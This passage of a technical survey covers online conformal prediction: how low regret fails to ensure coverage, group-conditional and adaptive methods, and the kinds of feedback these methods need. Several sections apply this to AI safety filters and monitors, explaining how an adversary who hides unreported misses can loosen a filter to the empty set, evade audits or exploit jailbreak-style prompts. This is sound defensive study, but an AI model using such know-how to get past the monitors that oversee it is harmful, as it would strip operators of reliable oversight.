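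However, low regret does not ensure coverage. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, give an example with a 50% coverage target, for which the pinball loss is half the distance between cutoff and score:

| | Score | Learner's cutoff | Learner's loss | Loss of a fixed cutoff of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd rounds | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
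| Even rounds | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

No fixed cutoff does better than 0.75. Over 10,000 rounds the learner loses 500 and the best fixed cutoff loses 1,250, so the learner's regret is −750. Yet its coverage is zero, because its cutoff is slightly too low every time. Its regret is still negative because its cutoff follows the scores up and down, which no fixed cutoff can do. The same happens with a 90% target if the learner's cutoffs are 0.49 and 0.99. The learner then loses 90 in total, compared with 250 for the best fixed cutoff, and again never covers the answer.

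Coverage can also be too high, as Liu and colleagues note. If every score is the same and the learner's cutoff shrinks towards that score from above, like the shrinking θ in the previous section's example, the regret per round goes to zero but coverage is 100%.

Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low regret does imply coverage when the scores are i.i.d. and sufficiently spread out and the learner chooses each cutoff without seeing the current input. The cutoff then cannot follow the scores. If the learner sees the input first, low regret does not imply coverage, even for i.i.d. data. For example, a coin toss could decide whether an input is of type A, with a score of 0.5, or type B, with a score of 1. A learner that recognises the type can then use cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.9, as in the table.

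Liu and colleagues repair the connection with a stricter quantity, linearised regret. The slope g_t of the pinball loss at the learner's cutoff q_t is 0.1 after a hit and −0.9 after a miss, for a 10% target. The linearised regret against a fixed cutoff u is the sum over all rounds of

g_t × (q_t − u).

Linearised regret is never smaller than ordinary regret, so the predictor that ignores the data still fails. It is also large when coverage is wrong, because the slopes add up to the difference between the target number of misses and the actual number, and if that sum is far from zero, the linearised regret is very large for some u. In the example from the table, every slope is −0.5, so the linearised regret over 10,000 rounds is 1,750 against u = 1 and 46,750 against u = 10. An algorithm that keeps the linearised regret small for every u must therefore keep the miss count close to its target.

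Their own algorithm, UP-OCP, does this by treating the cutoff as a bet. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and in each round stakes part of it on a miss. The amount staked is the cutoff. Wealth grows quickly during a run of misses, so the sets do too. The user doesn't have to choose a step size. For scores between 0 and 1 and a 10% target, the error rate differs from the target by at most 1.7 percentage points after 10,000 rounds and 0.2 after a million. The limits for ACI with γ = 0.005 are 1.8 and 0.02 points, so UP-OCP has a weaker bound in very long sequences. On the American Express prices, UP-OCP covered 93.2% of days against its 95% target, with no full sets and never more than four misses in a row.

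### Swap regret

A learner whose cutoff moves with the scores can also be judged separately at each cutoff it uses, using swap regret. In the example from the table, replacing 0.4 by 0.5 in the odd rounds and 0.9 by 1 in the even rounds would have removed the learner's entire loss, so its swap regret is 500 over 10,000 rounds.

The matching property for coverage is threshold-calibrated coverage. It requires the set to contain the true answer at the target rate among the rounds with any given cutoff. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret on the pinball loss implies this property, and vice versa. Both directions require the scores within each group of rounds to be spread out enough that a small change in the cutoff never changes the coverage much. For example, if every score were 0.5, a learner that always used a cutoff of 0.5 would have no swap regret but 100% coverage, whatever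 the target rate.

Threshold-calibrated coverage rules out any method that alternates between sets that are too large and sets that are too small. The predictor that ignores the data fails because its coverage is 100% at one cutoff and 0% at the other. ACI also fails when it oscillates around the right level, a possibility Bastani and colleagues had raised.

The stricter property is harder to learn. As with calibrated forecasts, too few misses at one cutoff cannot make up for too many at another. The bound for each cutoff tightens only as the learner uses that cutoff in more rounds, and part of the bound never shrinks, because it depends on how spread out the scores are. Liu and colleagues add that Bastani and colleagues' method, which has this kind of guarantee, adapts slowly to abrupt changes.

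A swap regret guarantee doesn't help the critical patients. If the hospital keeps the cutoff at two hours, the sets cover 90% of patients at the only cutoff in use. Regret and swap regret are both zero, because every cutoff between one and five hours has the same total loss.

### Groups named in advance

To protect critical patients, the hospital can require the right error rate within that group. Group-conditional coverage means having the right error rate in every group on a list, where the groups may overlap. Multivalid coverage means having it at each cutoff within each group. Ramalingam and colleagues show that multivalid coverage corresponds to low swap regret within each group, under the same condition on the scores.

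Group-conditional ACI (GCACI) extends ACI to groups of inputs. It keeps a number for each group, and an input's cutoff is the sum of the numbers for all the groups it belongs to. After a miss, GCACI raises each of those numbers by 0.9 times the step size, and after a hit it lowers each by 0.1 times the step size.

In the hospital example, suppose the number for "all patients" starts at 2 and the number for "critical patients" starts at 0. The first number still returns to the same value after every ten patients, but the second rises by 0.045 with each critical patient missed. The sets miss the first 68 critical patients and cover the next one. In the long run, the error rate among critical patients approaches 10%. The overall rate is unchanged, so most of the misses are now among routine patients.

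For groups that don't overlap, a simpler method is to run a separate copy of ACI in each. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the step size is 0.05, the number of misses in each group differs from its target by at most 21. If groups overlap, the copies may give different cutoffs for the same input, and always using the largest makes the prediction sets too big.

*Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (Bharti, Pal and colleagues, 2026) introduces POGO, which extends the betting idea behind UP-OCP to overlapping groups by using one imaginary gambler per group. The table compares bounds on the gap between a group's error rate and a 10% target, for 10,000 rounds and ten groups. The separate copies of ACI require groups that don't overlap.

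| Rounds in the group | Separate ACI, step size 0.05 | GCACI, step size 0.05 | POGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 13 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 66 points | 7.1 points |
| 500 | 4.2 points | no guarantee | 11 points |
| 100 | 21 points | no guarantee | 34 points |
| 10 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

"No guarantee" means that the bound allows a miss in every round of the group. For a group with ten rounds, none of the methods guarantees even one hit. Longer sequences help only if the group keeps appearing. The GCACI bound goes to zero if the group's size grows faster than √T, and the POGO bound does so if the size grows faster than ln T, which is about 14 for a million rounds.

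GCACI probably does better in practice than its bound suggests. In Ramalingam and colleagues' experiments, the groups' numbers grew much more slowly than the proof allows, and they conjecture that a stronger bound holds when every input is either fully in or fully outside each group. Bharti and colleagues report that another research group has proved a bound for this case that doesn't grow with T, but this bound roughly doubles with every added group. With 25 groups, it is tighter than the GCACI bound only after about 45 trillion rounds.

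Bharti and colleagues simulated 50 overlapping groups over 50,000 rounds, with the hardest groups each appearing in 5% of rounds. All but one of the group methods they tested kept the worst group's coverage within three percentage points of the target, for targets from 90% to 99%. UP-OCP, which controls only the overall average, covered some groups 70% of the time or less. They designed the data to make such methods fail, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

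Rahman and colleagues likewise set a separate threshold for each type of field in a tool call. Their guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new fields to be exchangeable, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the thresholds. As in ordinary conformal prediction, a type with n calibration examples can't have a budget below 1/(n + 1). They had 145 to 531 target fields per language model, enough for a 1% budget. But they never had more than 22 credential fields, such as passwords, which is too few for a budget below about 4%, so they merged the rarest types into one group.

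Protection also reduced utility, a measure of how much legitimate work still gets through. At a 1% budget, the separate thresholds kept violations in target fields at or below 0.3% for all six language models, but utility was between 9.4% and 14.9%. Methods with a single threshold reached up to 43% utility, with violation rates of up to 21.2%. These figures come from a detector with access to the attacker's own text, which a deployed detector would not have.

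All these methods need the list of groups in advance and a way to determine which groups an input belongs to before they output a set. If an attacker finds a kind of input that nobody listed, all the misses that the overall average allows can still fall on those inputs.

### Every stretch of rounds

Misses can also cluster in time. Bhatnagar and colleagues give the example of scores that equal 1 in the first half of the sequence and 100 in the second. A learner with low regret over the whole sequence may still do badly throughout one half.

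ACI with a constant step size already limits the excess misses in every stretch of rounds, because the sum in its proof can start at any round. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.05, no stretch has more than 22 misses beyond its target number. But the cycle of nine full sets and one empty set stays within an even tighter limit, so good coverage in every stretch is not evidence that the sets are informative.

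Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore bound the strongly adaptive regret. For each length k, this is the largest pinball regret over any k consecutive rounds, measured against the best fixed cutoff for those rounds alone. Their algorithm, SAOCP, starts a new copy of online gradient descent in every round. In the basic version, a copy started in round t runs for as many rounds as the largest power of two that divides t, so a copy started in round 96 runs for 32 rounds. The algorithm averages the cutoffs of all running copies, giving more weight to those that have performed well. After a sudden change, some running copies are always recent enough to have used little of the old data. The number of running copies grows only with the logarithm of t.

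If scores lie between 0 and D, the regret of SAOCP in every stretch of k rounds is at most

15D√(k(ln T + 1)),

for all lengths k at once. This order of growth is nearly the best possible, but the constant is large. With T = 10,000 and D = 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for every stretch shorter than about 2,800 rounds.

The long-run guarantee on coverage also becomes weaker. The coverage error of the version of gradient descent inside SAOCP provably shrinks like T^(−1/4), apart from a logarithmic factor, compared with 1/T for ACI. The bound for SAOCP itself depends on how smoothly its weights change. Bhatnagar and colleagues need assumptions about the distribution of the scores to prove that SAOCP covers at the right rate in every stretch.

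They tested the methods on 4,227 daily time series, with 120 test rounds each and a 90% coverage target. For each series, they found the 20-round window in which coverage was furthest from the target. With a forecasting model based on decision trees, the average gap in that window was 21 percentage points for SAOCP, 31 for an earlier version of DtACI, and 47 for ordinary conformal prediction. Even an ideal predictor would have some bad windows, because coverage over 20 rounds varies by chance with a standard deviation of 6.7 points.

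### The price of a strict average

Another way to strengthen the guarantee is to keep the overall average closer to its target. Gui and colleagues measure strictness by a number β between 0 and 1. A method meets the constraint if, on every sequence and after any number of rounds T, its error rate is within κT^(−β) of the target, where κ is a constant. The miss count can then deviate from its target by up to κT^(1−β). At β = 0 the constraint may not rule out any method. At β = 1, which ACI with a constant step size achieves, the miss count stays within κ of its target however many rounds there are.

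They compare such methods on i.i.d. data with an ideal predictor, whose sets miss with probability exactly α in every round. The disagreement is the number of rounds in which the true answer lies in one predictor's set but not in the other's. In the worst case over i.i.d. distributions, every method that meets the constraint has an expected disagreement of at least order

T^max(1/2, β).

The exponent is 1/2 for every β up to 1/2 and then rises with β, a change that Gui and colleagues call a phase transition. Two effects explain it. The first is that estimating the right cutoff from past scores causes errors that add up to order √T, as the previous section noted for ordinary conformal prediction. No method avoids errors of this order, even without a constraint.

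The constraint worsens performance because even the ideal predictor can break it. The ideal predictor's misses are independent random events, so for α = 10% the miss count after a million rounds has a standard deviation of 300. With β = 0.3 and κ = 1, the allowance is about 15,800, and random variation almost never exceeds it. With β = 0.7 the allowance is about 63, so the method has to keep correcting the count by covering answers that the ideal predictor would miss or missing answers that it would cover.

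A rough calculation shows the size of this penalty. A random count confined to a range of width w is at the edges, where corrections are necessary, for a share of the time proportional to 1/w. With w of order T^(1−β), there are about T/T^(1−β) = T^β corrections. At β = 1/2 the two penalties are of the same order, so strictness does not worsen the rate up to that point.

Gui and colleagues prove that their override method from the previous section achieves the best possible rate. The method overrides with either the full set or the empty set, as the predictor at the start of this section did, but only in emergencies. In simulations with 250,000 rounds, the corrections did almost no harm at β = 0.3 and grew at about the predicted rate at β = 0.7.

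ACI produces more disagreement than necessary. With steps proportional to t^(−(1−β)), it meets the same constraint, but its cutoff keeps fluctuating around the right value by an amount proportional to the square root of the step size. Over T rounds, these fluctuations cause disagreement of order T^((1+β)/2), provided the density of the scores is neither too high nor too low anywhere. The table leaves out constant factors.

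| β | Permitted deviation of the miss count, T = 1,000,000 | Best possible disagreement | Disagreement of ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15,800 | 1,000 | 7,900 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 15,800 | 126,000 |

Guarantees for every sequence can also require larger sets. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* compares a method's intervals with the shortest fixed interval that would have reached the target coverage in hindsight. It proves that any method whose intervals stay within a given multiple of that length on every sequence must make extra mistakes.

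### Each round or every sequence

Some statisticians conclude that a long-run average is the wrong criterion. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, distinguish the "gap of average", which is the error in average coverage, from the "average of gaps". They measure how far the probability that the set contains the true answer, given all past data, is from the target in each round, and add up these gaps over all rounds. For the predictor that ignores the data, the gap is 10 percentage points in each of the 9,000 rounds with a full set and 90 points in each of the 1,000 rounds with an empty set. The average gap is therefore 18 points, although the average coverage is exactly 90%. A small average gap guarantees a small error in average coverage, but the reverse is false.

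Their measure needs a probability in each round, so they assume the data points are independent, though their distribution may change over time. Their algorithm, DriftOCP, divides time into blocks, each three times as long as the one before, and sets the cutoff for each block from the scores in the previous one. If the share of hits in any stretch of rounds since the block began is too far from 90% to be chance, the algorithm starts again with short blocks.

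If the distribution changes abruptly N times, the sum of the gaps is of order √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. With three changes in 10,000 rounds, this is 200, or an average gap of two percentage points. If the distribution changes gradually by a total amount K, the sum is of order √T + K^(1/3) T^(2/3). Liang and colleagues prove that no method that sets its cutoffs from past scores can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors.

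The constants behind these rates are less encouraging because the theorem uses very cautious alarm thresholds. Suppose a block begins around round 10,000, and the distribution changes so that every set misses. The alarm sounds only after about 7,500 misses in a row, unless the block ends first and the algorithm sets a new cutoff. Lower thresholds would react faster, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

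The independence assumption also excludes an adaptive adversary, which chooses inputs based on the learner's past decisions. DriftOCP's guarantee does not apply against such an adversary, but ACI's long-run guarantee still does.

Liu and colleagues defend the assumption-free approach on similar grounds. They accept that a predictor can reach the right average trivially, so they judge methods by coverage and set size together. They also point out that the usual tuning on held-out examples can't be relied on when data are adversarial, because later data may not resemble those examples. They therefore prefer methods without a step size.

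The disagreement is partly about which failures to expect. If conditions drift but nobody is responding to the predictor, the average of gaps is more informative because it bounds how wrong the predictor is in a typical round. If someone may be responding, the average of gaps relies on probabilities that may not exist in a form anyone can estimate. Gui and colleagues argue that users rarely know in advance which situation they are in, and their emergency rule lets users prepare for both. The rule works with any underlying method, including one that detects drift, and ensures that the long-run constraint holds on every sequence. They leave open how to keep the sets informative, and the coverage in each round close to its target, when the distribution drifts.

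## The feedback these methods need

The emergency rule of Gui and colleagues counts misses, and every other method in the last two sections also depends on knowing when a set missed. The learner therefore needs prompt, accurate feedback on whether its last answer was wrong. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's share price gets that feedback the next day, but the operator of a filter that screens requests to a chatbot may never get it, because a disguised harmful request that gets through looks the same as a harmless one. Unless the sender reveals the miss or someone else notices it, the operator records it as a success.

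### Partial labels

The most informative feedback is the full label in every round, which lets the learner work out how every cutoff would have done, including those it didn't use. Hedge relies on this, and its regret over T rounds with K options is of order √(T ln K), which is the best possible. If the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose, called bandit feedback, the order is √(KT), as *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) recounts. For 200 options and 10,000 rounds, these expressions come to about 230 and 1,414.

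Semi-bandit feedback lies between the two. The learner sees the label only if its set contained it, as when a clerk picks the right answer from a shortlist or ticks "none of these". *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) treats each of K possible thresholds as an option. If the learner sees the label, it can work out the result for every threshold. If it doesn't, it knows that every smaller set would also have missed, but not how much larger the set should have been.

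They prove that, with high probability, the miss rate exceeds its target by at most order √(K ln K / T), even against an adaptive adversary. In their test on ImageNet photographs, with K = 200 thresholds, T = 50,000 rounds and a 15% target, the bound is about 0.15 before constant factors, roughly as large as the target, so the guarantee is weak. The measured miss rate still approached the target, both with a fixed scoring function and with one that changed over time. Bastani and colleagues' method, which receives every label, produced smaller sets.

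A right-or-wrong signal is weaker still. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a language model that answers a question if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise says that it doesn't know. The user gives an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down but never supplies the correct answer. The aim is to limit the share of wrong answers among those given.

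If the model answers with confidence 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same answer, so one thumbs down counts against all of them. If the model abstains, the learner gets no feedback on whether the answer would have been right. Applying each piece of feedback to all the thresholds it covers reduces the regret from order √(TK ln K) to order √(T ln K), or from about 2,150 to 215 for 100 thresholds and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The number of wrong answers then exceeds the permitted share of answers by at most order √T. The guarantee is weak for a model that rarely answers, since 100 extra errors are 1% of 10,000 answers but 20% of 500.

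This method relies on users who want correct answers and say so when they don't get them, but someone who has just obtained dangerous instructions has no reason to press thumbs down.

### Late, missing and false reports

Even complete feedback may arrive late. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses ACI when each result becomes available τ rounds after the prediction. Its version amounts to τ separate copies of ACI that take turns, each adjusting its own level. With τ = 10, one copy handles rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on, and another rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on.

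Each copy keeps the original guarantee, but the deviations add up. With a 10% target, a starting level of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, one copy can exceed its target by at most 21 misses, and ten copies by 210. After 10,000 rounds, the bound on the gap between the actual and target error rates rises from 1.8 to 18 percentage points, though it still goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. An adversary can force 230 misses in a row before ACI outputs the full set, up from 23 with one copy.

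How much a delay matters depends on how quickly old errors become irrelevant. In simulations where each forecast error resembled the one before, El Halabi and Brandt found that performance depended strongly on the ratio of the delay to the time this resemblance took to fade. The ratio predicted performance less well when the size of the errors persisted but their values did not.

Sometimes the label arrives only in some rounds. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, consider a robot whose human expert corrects it now and then. If feedback arrives with a known probability p, the learner updates its cutoff only when it does, and divides the step size by p so that each observed result also stands for the unobserved ones. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, extend the method to use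 prior knowledge about the scores, and their bound on the expected gap depends on the lowest feedback probability in any round. For the basic method with scores between 0 and 1, a 10% target, a step size of 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is (1 + 0.05/p)/500:

| Probability of feedback | Bound on the expected gap | Rise in the cutoff after one observed miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 points | 0.045 |
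| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.45 |
| 1% | 1.2 points | 4.5 |

The bound worsens slowly, but the sets become erratic. With 1% feedback, an observed miss at a cutoff of 0.5 raises the cutoff to 5. Since no score exceeds 1, the learner then outputs the full set until it has observed nine hits, which takes about 900 rounds. Zhao and colleagues saw the same effect on Amazon share prices with one label in ten. Dividing by p made the intervals much larger when the step size was large, while smaller steps gave tight intervals with the desired coverage.

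The probability of feedback may depend on the input and on past rounds, but not on whether the prediction set missed. Suppose users confirm half of all hits but report only 5% of misses, and the learner assumes that hits and misses are equally likely to be reported. If it targets a 10% miss rate, its cutoff settles where 10% of the reports are misses, and the true miss rate is about 53%, whatever the data.

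Reports can also be false. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) bounds the effect of two kinds of error, false alarms (hits reported as misses) and hidden misses (misses reported as hits). If both occur at random with the same probability, false alarms outnumber hidden misses because there are more hits to misreport. With a 10% miss rate and 5% of reports wrong, 10,000 rounds contain about 450 false alarms and 50 hidden misses. The prediction sets therefore grow too large, as they did in the paper's image experiments with random errors.

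An opponent would hide only misses. If 300 misses in 10,000 rounds are recorded as hits, the update keeps the reported miss rate near 10%, but the true rate is about 13%. The theorem allows a gap of 3.5 percentage points in this case. More rounds don't remove the gap if the opponent keeps hiding misses at the same rate.

Wang and colleagues propose two repairs. The first ignores reports that cannot be true, such as a miss when the learner output the full set or a hit when it output the empty set. This stops the cutoff from drifting out of range, but false reports on all other sets still affect it. The second adds probe rounds, in which the learner outputs a full or an empty set so that it knows the true result and can compare it with the report. The learner uses these comparisons to estimate how often reports are wrong and corrects for that. If reporting errors are independent and equally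 likely in every round, the gap goes to zero with enough rounds and probes.

An opponent who lies only about real attacks breaks this assumption, because the reports on the probes may all be honest. Probing is also awkward for a filter, because a probe that is certain to fail requires the filter to let through a request known to be harmful.

### Feedback on one kind of answer

Reviewers often check only what a safety filter blocks. This is a version of apple tasting, in which a learner decides whether to taste or discard each apple and finds out whether it was rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) uses the spam filter from the first section as an example. The spam filter gets feedback only on what it lets through. The safety filter gets feedback only on what it blocks, so its hidden errors are the dangerous items it lets through.

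Suppose exactly one wording out of infinitely many is harmful. With full feedback, a filter can allow everything until the first harmful request and block that wording from then on, making only one error. If reviewers see only blocked requests, this filter gets no feedback, because it starts by blocking nothing. It has to block some requests so that reviewers can check them. If it blocks a random 1% of requests over 10,000 rounds, it blocks up to about 100 harmless ones, and an attacker who keeps repeating the harmful wording succeeds about 100 times on average before one of those requests is blocked.

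Raman and colleagues prove that, when some rule in the class is always right, the best possible expected number of errors is constant, of order √T, or of order T. The √T case doesn't occur with full feedback. The example of the harmful wording is a √T case. If instead all wordings except one were harmful, the filter could make only one error by blocking everything until a reviewer found the exception.

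Apple tasting belongs to a wider family called partial monitoring games, in which what the learner sees after an action need not reveal its loss. According to *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), games with finitely many actions and outcomes fall into four classes:

| Class | Best possible regret | T = 1,000,000, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | constant | 1 |
| Easy | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
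| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 |

Apple tasting is easy. A filter whose operator never learns the truth about any request, blocked or allowed, plays a hopeless game.

### Answering or asking

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a learner that gets no feedback on the sets it outputs. In each round it either outputs a set or asks for the correct label, but not both. They have in mind systems in which a cheap monitor handles most requests and passes a few to a human or a stronger model. The game is hard in the sense used in the table. Asking for a label always uses up a round, whereas in apple tasting the action that reveals the truth may also be the right one.

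The online conformal prediction with queries (OCPQ) algorithm needs a classifier that assigns a probability to each label. For a threshold m, the prediction set contains every label whose probability is within m of the highest one, so it contains only the most likely label at m = 0 and every label at m = 1. The learner chooses from a finite list M of thresholds that includes 0 and 1.

The operator picks a number β between 0 and 1, which sets the balance between coverage and small sets. A threshold m earns 1 − m(1 − β) if its set contains the right label and nothing if it doesn't. Asking also earns nothing. The full set therefore earns β in every round, while a correct single label earns 1. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choices, the algorithm works as follows:

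1. Give every threshold an estimated loss of 0.
2. In each round, ask for the label with probability ε. Once the label is known, work out what each threshold would have earned, and add (1 − earnings)/ε to its estimated loss.
3. Otherwise, pick a threshold at random with probability proportional to e^(−η × estimated loss) and output its set. The estimates stay the same.

This is Hedge, updated only in the rounds with a question. Dividing by ε makes up for the rounds without one. In any round, the expected addition to a threshold's estimate is ε × (1 − earnings)/ε, which equals its actual loss. The expected regret, measured in earnings, is at most

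(ln|M|)/η + εT + (η/ε)T,

where |M| is the number of thresholds. The first term is the cost of starting without knowing which threshold is best, the second is the cost of asking, and the third comes from the noise in estimates that rest on few labels. With ε = T^(−1/3) and η = T^(−2/3) × √(ln|M|), the bound becomes T^(2/3) × (2√(ln|M|) + 1). No algorithm can achieve a slower rate of growth in this game unless β = 1, when the full set is always optimal. Choosing when to ask based on the input or the history doesn't improve the worst case either.

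A bound on coverage follows in two steps. The best threshold earns at least βT, because the full set does, so the learner earns at least βT minus its regret. The learner earns at most 1 per covered round and nothing otherwise, so it must have covered at least that many rounds. Hence

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln|M|) + 1)/T^(1/3).

Rounds with a question count as not covered. With 20 thresholds, the bound gives:

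| Rounds (T) | Share of rounds with a question | Expected number of questions | Guaranteed coverage below β by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 464 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.045 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.0045 |

For β = 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, the guarantee is about 69%. ACI with a 10% target and the settings used earlier guarantees at least 88% over the same number of rounds, but it requires the result of every round. The 69% is an average over the learner's random choices, and the version that holds with 95% probability guarantees only about 26%.

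The theorem assumes an oblivious adversary, so its guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords requests after seeing which ones got through. Skalse and colleagues leave that case to future work. The methods for semi-bandit feedback and for thumbs-up-or-down feedback do cover adaptive adversaries, but they receive some feedback after every answer.

### A test on prompts

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts to language models that includes plain prompts and prompts rewritten to get past safeguards. The task was to classify each prompt as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. They trained a small classifier on 10,719 plain prompts only. On a separate test set, it correctly classified 78.5% of plain prompts and 59.1% of rewritten ones.

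They then ran OCPQ on 8,584 plain prompts and, separately, on 6,404 adversarial ones, ten times each. It asked for a label in about 5% of rounds. With β = 0.75 on the adversarial prompts, the results depended on the number of thresholds:

| Thresholds | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Average set size (out of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 77.6% | 5.75 |
| 64 | 48% | 72.1% | 2.99 |

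Using more than 64 thresholds made little difference. Excluding the rounds with a question, coverage was about 82% and 76%. The measured values are far above the guarantee, which must hold for the worst sequence.

Skalse and colleagues also compared OCPQ, with 32 thresholds, to ACI, which saw the label after every prompt. As expected, ACI produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but they describe the gap as surprisingly small given that OCPQ saw about one label in twenty.

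The test provides little evidence about attackers who adapt to the filter. Each run presented the prompts in random order, so the stream was exchangeable, and an operator could have labelled the first 5% and used ordinary conformal prediction on the rest. The coverage figure also counts a harmful prompt whose set contains only "safe" the same as one kind of risk mistaken for another. And a set that contains "safe" together with two risk classes doesn't settle whether to block the prompt.

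### Unreported failures and random audits

Suppose a filter adjusts its strictness by the ACI rule and counts every round without a complaint as a success. The target failure rate is 10%, the level starts at 0.1 and the step size is 0.005. An opponent gets harmful requests through and never reports them. Each round without a complaint raises the level by 0.0005, which loosens the filter. After about 1,800 rounds the level passes 1, the equivalent of outputting the empty set, and the operator has recorded no failures.

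ACI's guarantee fails here because nobody records the empty set's misses, so the level keeps rising. A larger step size only makes it rise faster.

Random audits fix this problem. The operator picks rounds by a private random draw, and a trusted reviewer determines the right answer in those rounds whether or not anyone has complained. The opponent doesn't know which rounds will be audited, so it can't selectively hide failures. If 5% of requests lead to a failure, 464 audits find about 23 failures on average, and the estimated failure rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. OCPQ's questions are audits of this kind, and they also keep the learner from acting on an audited request before the reviewer has seen it.

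Audit rates can vary between requests. An operator could check half of the suspicious requests and 1% of the others, then divide each observed failure by its audit probability, as Zhao and colleagues do. But every request needs some chance of being audited. If reviewers check only suspicious requests, an attacker whose requests look innocent goes undetected. Each failure found among the requests audited at 1% would count as 100, so the estimate for that group would be very noisy.

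Audits are much less useful for rare failures. Suppose 10 harmful requests get through in 10,000 rounds and the operator audits 464 rounds (4.6%) at random. The chance that the audits miss all 10 is about 62%. Even if the audits find no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.64%, or about 64 failures in 10,000 rounds. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 audits without a failure.

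Audits also depend on the reviewer. If a disguised request fools both the filter and the reviewer, the audit records the miss as a success. The same happens when requests are harmful only in combination and the reviewer sees them one at a time.

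## What a long-run guarantee says about a single failure

Even if the operator learns the truth about every request, a long-run guarantee still allows individual failures. Such failures are tolerable when the worst is a wrongly blocked request, but not when the worst is a catastrophe, a loss that later good performance cannot repair. As Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn*, a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards.

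### The first error

As the first section explained, an adversary who knows a filter's probability of blocking can make it err with probability at least one half, even in the first round.

The learner does worse when there are more possible answers. If there are K answers, its error probabilities, one for each answer that could be right, add up to K − 1, so at least one of them is 1 − 1/K or more. For the 14 classes in Skalse and colleagues' test on prompts, this minimum is about 93%.

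The same argument applies in every later round. If the adversary chooses each answer by tossing a fair coin, the filter has a 1/1,024 chance of making no errors in ten rounds, whatever it has learned.

Knowing that one rule on a list is always right doesn't prevent the first error. With ten rules, the halving algorithm makes at most three mistakes on a sequence of any length. But if two of the rules disagree about some request, the adversary can present that request first and choose the answer that makes the learner err with probability at least one half. The learner can be certain only about requests on which all the rules not yet ruled out agree.

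Liaw and Plaut describe a more extreme version, the "Heaven or Hell problem". One of two actions brings unlimited benefit and the other unlimited harm, and the learner can only find out which is which by trying one, so it can do no better than guess.

### ACI with a tiny target

The first-error argument doesn't apply to a learner that may output the full set, so an operator might hope to exclude failures by giving ACI a very small target. Suppose the target α and the starting level α_1 are both 0.0001, or one miss in 10,000 rounds, and the step size γ is 0.005. The two-sided bound from the section on ACI allows about 200 misses in 10,000 rounds, but the limit on the excess alone is much tighter. The number of misses minus αT equals (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ, and Gibbs and Candès prove that the level never falls below −γ, so

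number of misses ≤ αT + α_1/γ + 1.

Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is 1 + 0.02 + 1 = 2.02, so ACI misses at most twice.

The first miss can still come in round 1. At a level of 0.0001, and with fewer than 10,000 past scores, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the highest past score. In Gibbs and Candès's stock experiment, which used 1,250 past scores, the highest would have been the worst forecast error in about five years, so a crash that caused a larger error would have been a miss.

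The miss lowers the level from 0.0001 to −0.0048995. Each later hit raises it by only 0.0000005, so ACI outputs the full set for the next 9,799 rounds. In round 9,801 the level is back at 0, and an adversary can cause the second miss. ACI did nothing to prevent the first failure, and it reacted by outputting uninformative sets for almost the whole remaining sequence.

The table shows the effect of the target when α_1 equals α and γ is 0.005.

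| Target error rate | Misses allowed in 10,000 rounds | Misses in a row that lead to the full set | Rounds with the full set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 103 | 3 | 97 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 1 | 799 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 1 | 9,799 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 1 | 99,799 |

ACI can miss once even with a target of zero. The level can never rise under that target, so after the first miss ACI outputs the full set forever. The operator can postpone the first miss by starting the level at −0.005, but with a target of 0.01% ACI outputs the full set for the first 10,000 rounds.

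A long period without failures also shrinks ACI's prediction sets. Suppose an adversary presents a million answers that the model predicts perfectly. Each hit raises the level by 0.0000005, so it climbs to about 0.5, and the set now contains only answers that fit the forecast about as well as the median past answer did, or better. The adversary can then cause 101 misses in a row before ACI outputs the full set. These misses are consistent with the target, since 101 misses in 1,000,101 rounds is an error rate of about 0.01%.

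### The size of the loss

Hedge's regret bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss B, because the operator has to divide all losses by B before running the algorithm:

expected regret ≤ B√(T ln N / 2).

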